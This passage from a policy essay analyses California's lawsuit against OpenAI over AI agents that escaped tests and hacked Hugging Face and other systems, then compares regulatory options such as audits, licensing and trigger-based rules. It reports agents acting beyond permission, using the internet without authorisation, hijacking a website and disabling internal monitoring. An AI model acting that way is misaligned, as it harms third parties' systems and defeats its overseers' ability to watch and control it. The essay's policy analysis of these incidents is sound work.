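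But the state says it still lacks the details. Bonta's office served a subpoena on September 30. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Johnson (2026) describes this in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* as an accusation that OpenAI repeatedly obstructed the inquiry. A judge can order a company to hand over evidence, so the lawsuit may produce documents that the subpoenas did not.

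OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has found. In its statement, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated constructively with the attorney general. In the statement, OpenAI did not dispute the figure of 80.

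OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some merit. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. The state's case also draws on information OpenAI chose to publish. It cites the company's October report that agents used inside OpenAI had been able to disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI also acknowledged in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response, which helps the state argue that the attack was foreseeable.

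Other developers will therefore pay attention to why OpenAI wins or loses. If the court penalises it for keeping most of its incidents secret, they will have a reason to disclose more. If its own admissions are the most damaging evidence, their lawyers will advise them to write less, for fear of creating evidence against themselves. TEPCO resisted safety rules before Fukushima partly because of a similar fear.

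### How much could OpenAI have to pay?

California is asking for up to $2,500 from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If the court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum penalty for the two together would be $400,000. OpenAI's finance chief said in January 2026 that its annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. At that rate, $400,000 is about ten minutes of revenue.

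The total could be much larger, because the law does not define what counts as one violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge counted individual marketing communications as violations. If a court found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and counted each person as a violation, the maximum would be $5 billion, or a quarter of the company's annual revenue. But the state would have to show that OpenAI's claims about testing had reached those people, and judges can set penalties well below the maximum.

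| What the court counts as a violation | Maximum for both defendants | Share of $20 billion in annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 80 losses of control | $400,000 | 0.002% |
| Each of 700 agents in the attack | $3.5 million | 0.02% |
| Each of a million misled Californians | $5 billion | 25% |

Bonta also wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI never sold the prototype, so the state would have to link income from other products to unsafe testing or misleading claims.

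Court orders could matter more than money. The state wants a judge to make OpenAI end the alleged nuisance, which might mean requiring better isolation and monitoring before it runs similar tests. The judge would then have to decide how much isolation is enough, in effect writing a binding safety standard for one company because the legislature had not written one. OpenAI's competitors would not have to follow that standard, but might do so to avoid being sued.

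### Other states and the European Commission

Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack in August, and other attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. Most of the states' lawsuits against OpenAI instead concern ChatGPT's effects on its users. At least eight states were already suing over those effects when California filed its case, according to Boone.

Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, before the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that ChatGPT encourages self-harm and violence, causes addiction and collects data from children without proper parental oversight, according to the Florida Attorney General. It brings ten claims, including negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, PPC Land (2026) reports. It also seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

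Florida's case is a more ordinary example of ex post enforcement than California's. Florida says that people have already been harmed, so a court can examine what happened to them and whether ChatGPT caused it. California is mostly asking a court to prevent harm that has not happened yet. Developers would therefore learn little from a Florida victory about their liability for dangerous tests that injure nobody.

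Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month, over agents that had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Commission's power to act may depend on that exemption, which some lawyers argue covers the tests.

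The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that the tests stopped being internal once agents began attacking other companies over the internet. OpenAI could answer that it never meant to test anything outside its own environment. The exemption also seems to fit the unreleased prototype better than the other model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released by late August.

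A fine under the Act could be far larger than California's lowest figure. The maximum is 3% of worldwide revenue, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. But the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on August 2, about three weeks after the attack ended, so OpenAI could also dispute whether it could be fined for what happened in July.

### Acting on a precursor

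After a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in 1977, nobody used the incident to make other nuclear plants safer before the Three Mile Island accident. The response to the attack on Hugging Face has been better so far. Outside researchers examined the attack within weeks, and the state went to court before agents like these had killed anyone. Ex post enforcement can therefore begin before a catastrophe if a smaller incident gives a court a case to judge.

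The state's ability to sue was important because Hugging Face, the direct victim, had little reason to. Its losses were limited, and its chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. Weil's proposal to add punitive damages for near misses depends on the victim suing. Public nuisance law let Bonta act for everyone whose computers might be at risk, without waiting for Hugging Face.

The case has not yet shown that such lawsuits make developers more careful. OpenAI tightened its controls in July and paused some work on Astra in August, before California sued. It may have feared legal action, bad publicity or another break-in to its own systems. No court has ruled on the state's claims, and a judge could decide that the attack was not foreseeable or that the risk of future attacks is too uncertain to count as a nuisance.

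This precursor was also unusually easy to notice. The agents carried out more than 17,000 automated actions against a technology company whose security staff detected them. A quieter attack on a less capable victim might never have been discovered. According to Mission Local, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, and the public learned of it only when Reuters reported it months later. OpenAI's staff had also seen agents using the internet without permission in May, but the public did not learn of that warning until after the attack on Hugging Face.

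## Should the law demand more than disclosure, or less?

After the attack on Hugging Face, American politicians and AI developers proposed much stronger rules than they had accepted a year earlier. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a federal law that would let the government block the training or release of a dangerous model. A week later, California legislators introduced two bills that would give a state agency similar powers. Others think legislators should leave AI development to existing law, or require only disclosure until researchers know more about making AI safe.

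These disagreements come partly from different assumptions about how much a regulator knows, how fast the technology changes, and whether a smaller failure will give warning before a catastrophe.

| Position | What the regulator knows | Speed of change | Warning before a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on existing law and regulate uses of AI | Too little to judge how developers build a model, but enough to judge a harmful use | Too fast for rules about development to stay sensible | Likely, from harms small enough for courts to handle |
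| Stop at transparency | Too little to set standards, but enough to learn from disclosures | Slow enough for legislators to act on what they learn | Likely, and visible in what companies disclose |
| Add independent audits | Enough to tell a competent auditor from a bad one | Slow enough for an auditor's findings to matter | Likely, but companies may miss it or hide it |
| Require licences, or let officials block a model | Enough to recognise an unacceptable risk | Too fast to wait for new legislation | May come too late or not at all |

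### Relying on existing law

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, has argued that legislators should regulate harmful uses of AI instead of its development. Fraud is illegal whether the fraudster uses an AI model or a telephone. A hospital that buys an AI agent can insist on a contract that makes the supplier pay if the agent fails. The same model can write a school essay or a computer virus, so how it is used may be a better guide to the danger than its size. Newsom made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047. Weil's argument about disagreement also supports this position, since a court can compensate an injured person without deciding how dangerous AI is in general.

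Regulating only uses works if nothing serious goes wrong before somebody uses the model. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when there was no harmful user to punish. California could still sue under laws much older than AI, so the attack is evidence against regulating only uses, not against relying on existing law. If the lawsuit makes developers test more safely, it will support relying on existing law. If it fails because the old laws don't cover the attack, or if an accident costs more than a developer can pay, the argument for new rules will be stronger.

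### Stopping at transparency

In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic made the best-known argument for requiring only transparency. The company feared that a binding standard would require the wrong precautions.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) supports this worry. It examined a regulatory framework that OpenAI had proposed and found that OpenAI had worked out preemption, the power of federal law to override state law, much more fully than the measurement methods, risk thresholds and institutions for assessors on which the rest of the framework depended. Policymakers would have to create most of these themselves.

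Anthropic has since changed its position. Amodei wrote in June that AI needed "more serious and binding regulation" than transparency rules, comparing it with cars, aircraft and medicines, according to Quartz (2026). His main concern was how fast AI was improving. Amodei noted in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years, models had gone from hardly producing one sensible line of code to writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. This is a good argument that waiting has become riskier, but it does not address Anthropic's earlier worry.

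Transparency rules would look inadequate if developers honestly disclosed serious dangers and released their models anyway, or if serious incidents never appeared in the reports the law requires. The second has arguably happened. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan explains in the *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) that much of what the public knows about recent losses of control comes from companies' voluntary reports. But California could fix that by widening its definition of an incident, without setting any safety standard.

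### Adding auditors

*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. Illinois has already passed a law requiring them. An audit is only useful if the auditor is competent and willing to upset the company.

A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would have let auditors certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI warned that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits, as Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. San Diego's restaurant inspectors inflated grades even though restaurants did not choose them. Auditors who hope a developer will rehire them have a stronger reason to be generous than those inspectors did.

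Some proposals would instead place evaluators inside the company. An evaluator who worked at OpenAI every day might have seen the warnings in May that a yearly auditor could have missed. If the state assigns the evaluators, the developer cannot choose a lenient one. But the evaluators may still come to share the assumptions of the people they work beside.

If audited developers have as many serious incidents as others, audits are probably not worth much. Audits would also be inadequate if developers carried on despite the dangers auditors found, since auditors can only report dangers, not order anyone to stop.

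### Amodei's five principles

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would let the government order a developer to stop. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the law's five parts.

A developer would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testing organisations they license, would test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, or internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants the government to follow a well-defined procedure so that officials cannot make arbitrary or secret decisions. Evaluators would also work inside every frontier developer with "roughly employee-like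 access".

The other two parts concern speed. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement. Developers would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to help develop the next one, and *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days. Amodei also wants the law to moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

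The waiting period would matter most if AI made research much faster. Suppose a developer could build a new model in a week with help from the previous one. The developer could produce 52 generations of models a year without a waiting period, but fewer than four with a 90-day wait. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which would allow about 17. But a waiting period does not limit how much better each generation is, so a developer could release fewer generations with larger improvements in each.

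Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He also thinks voluntary promises are not enough, because one company that breaks them could endanger the public. The leading developers had already signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29.

A power to block models is useful only if officials can recognise the dangerous ones. Supporters should lose confidence in it if regulators approve models that soon cause serious incidents, or refuse models that turn out to be safe elsewhere. They should also worry if developers move abroad. Amodei proposes responding to Chinese competition by combining domestic rules with strict export controls on chips and chip-making equipment.

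### Who would benefit from the rules?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies could afford to comply with the rules and start-ups could not. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that the costs are fixed, so big developers can absorb them, and that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

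Whether Sacks is right depends largely on who has to comply. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take up 0.2% of spending for a developer that spent $5 billion a year, 10% for one that spent $100 million, and half for one that spent $20 million. A law that exempted companies spending less than $100 million would spare most start-ups, but it would still favour the largest developers over a competitor just above the threshold. It would also fail to cover some small models that anyone can download and modify, which worry safety advocates.

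Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a different objection to an earlier essay by Amodei. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself, especially when Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, gives some support to Karpf's objection. According to Hashim, the Commerce Department would have needed a federal court order to block a dangerous model. The court would not have deferred to the department or the evaluators, and would have had to consider any harm from blocking the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from failing to block it. Hashim did praise the draft's provisions on company security.

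Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted and that some ideas about slowing development were too new to turn into policy language (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). In December Amodei admitted that he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

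Sacks fears rules that would overburden small companies, but Anthropic's draft was flawed because it required too little of large ones. Legislators can take Amodei's principles seriously without letting any developer write the detailed rules.

### The federal draft and state law

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) explains that large frontier developers would have to write and carry out plans for addressing risks before releasing new models. They would also report critical safety incidents to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Center would write voluntary standards and receive $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft also covers whistleblowers and independent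 organisations that would verify developers' work.

In exchange, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years. The ban would cover California's law on disclosing training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, which reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill based on the draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Its requirements include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with different duties for developers of different sizes (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Hashim expects the bill to override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

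A single national rule would save developers from complying with many different state laws. But if Congress passed the draft in early 2027, states could not respond to a new danger from AI development until 2030. Anthropic said in June that state rules should remain unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal, according to Quartz. But even a rigorous law may soon be out of date. Nat Purser of AVERI, quoted by Hashim, argues that a federal law overriding state laws should at least create a system "that can evolve in time".

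The politics may change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation. Supporters would need two-thirds of each house to override a veto.

### California's two bills

On December 7, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would add binding safety duties and outside supervision to SB 53. Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, not just before release. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release.

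| | SB 53 | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power that makes a model "frontier" | More than 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| What makes a developer "large" | Revenue above $500 million a year | Spending above $100 million a year on frontier research and development |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 1 hour |

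The lower computing threshold comes from *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an analysis of both bills. Defining a large developer by its spending would cover a company that does a lot of dangerous research before it has much to sell.

AB 1 would also make developers report losses of control like those of summer 2026. If it had been in force, and OpenAI had recognised the June 27 alert as a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it by June 28, ten days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The state could then have ordered OpenAI to suspend the test. AB 1 would still not be a full licensing law, because developers could continue unless officials intervened.

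State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 goes further. It would require developers to report every month how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, and an independent party would verify the figures. The Office of Emergency Services could limit computing power for frontier research, require a minimum share for reducing risks, and delay the use of new models to automate AI research.

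Mowshowitz describes the research limits as proportional and reports that Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, is worried about them. If developers could use no more than 40% of their computing power for research, for example, a company that doubled its total computing power could also double its research. A start-up with few customers might have to cut its research sharply because it had little other work for its computers. A cap on the total amount of computing power used for research would avoid both problems, but officials would have to decide how much research was safe.

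Mowshowitz supports both bills, although he says he would not have endorsed anything like SB 27 a year earlier. He rejects the charge of regulatory capture because the bills' main restrictions apply only to frontier developers. That is a reasonable answer for small companies the restrictions don't cover, but not for a new frontier developer with few customers. Another California bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium.

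### Licensing without a licensing law

The federal government has already stopped a developer from offering its models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. An online service can't easily check every customer's nationality, so an order like this can force a company to withdraw a model from everyone. Anthropic withdrew both models until July 1.

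In early June, before the Commerce Department acted, President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, explains why the two measures together work like licensing. A developer can legally refuse early access but knows the government may use export controls against its product. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

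This arrangement gives officials much of the power of a licensing authority without the usual limits. A normal licensing law specifies what the applicant must prove, sets a procedure, and lets the applicant challenge a refusal. LawAI objects that officials are relying on legally questionable powers that were not designed for frontier AI, and that the company gets no due process. It wants Congress to fix this. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some AI executives who had supported Trump's promise of deregulation called his controls worse than anything President Biden had proposed.

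Export controls are also existing law, so developers may not be free to release what they like even if legislators pass no AI licensing statute. The decision may instead rest with officials who do not have to publish their reasons.

### Bad standards and lost time

Opponents of early standards warn that a bad one can last for years. American nuclear licensing, for example, concentrated on huge pipe breaks even though small leaks were much more likely. Supporters reply that a catastrophe, unlike a bad rule, cannot be reversed.

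Suppose a legislature can adopt a standard today that has an even chance of working, or wait two years for one that will certainly work. If today's standard fails, it gives no protection until the legislature replaces it. Waiting leaves people unprotected for two years, while acting today leaves them unprotected, on average, for half the time it takes to replace a failed standard. If the risk is the same every year, acting today is better only if the legislature can replace a failed standard in less than four years.

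The size of the catastrophe matters when legislators decide how much to spend on safety, but it doesn't help them choose between a doubtful standard now and a better one later, because both mistakes expose people to the same danger. For that choice, they need to know how quickly they could correct a mistake.

They also need to know when the danger will come. If most of it falls in the next two years, waiting for a perfect standard means protection comes too late. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which sponsors both California bills, thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027, though he stresses the uncertainty. If the danger instead keeps growing for a decade, a bad standard does more harm in its later years, which strengthens the case for waiting.

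The example leaves out the cost of compliance and the chance that a bad standard does harm, such as by taking researchers away from better work. Even so, people who want early standards should want an agency that can revise them. Anthropic's draft bill would have made revision very hard. It never allowed the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and it prevented the states from setting those standards themselves.

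### Rules that tighten when something happens

A legislature could avoid choosing between strict and lenient rules now by writing both and specifying what would trigger the stricter ones. Amodei suggested something similar in June when he called for mandatory testing and said more aggressive rules might be necessary if AI became more threatening, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold.

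| Trigger | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Officials can check it before the model is finished | It is a rough guide to danger, and better methods need less of it |
| Score on a test of dangerous abilities | It is closer to the actual danger | Developers can prepare for the test, and a good test may not exist |
| A serious incident | It provides evidence of a real failure | It may come too late |
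| Share of AI research done by AI | It gives warning of recursive self-improvement | The developer holds the data |

Any test will sometimes be wrong. Suppose five in every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but also flags 10% of the safe ones. It would flag about 14 models, of which only four or five would be dangerous, so banning every flagged model would mean banning mostly safe ones. Officials could instead delay flagged models briefly for closer testing and ban only those that failed again, which would make mistaken flags much less harmful.

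Somebody also has to decide whether a model has met the trigger. Under SB 53, developers choose their own thresholds and run their own tests. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project shows the weakness of this approach, since the company had no definitive test for the ability that would have required more safeguards. SB 27 would give important decisions to the Office of Emergency Services, which would need staff who understood AI research. Anthropic's draft would have left the decision to block a model to a federal court, which would be independent but might take months.

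These roles can be split. An evaluator inside the company could report that a model had met the trigger, and an agency could impose a temporary order within days. The developer could appeal to a court while the order was in force, and it would expire unless the agency justified it. This would let officials act quickly without giving them unlimited power to keep a product off the market.

Even a well-designed trigger binds only developers within the law's jurisdiction. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that the United States and China jointly develop guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify that each side follows them. Without verification, a government that slowed its own developers could not tell whether its rivals had slowed theirs.
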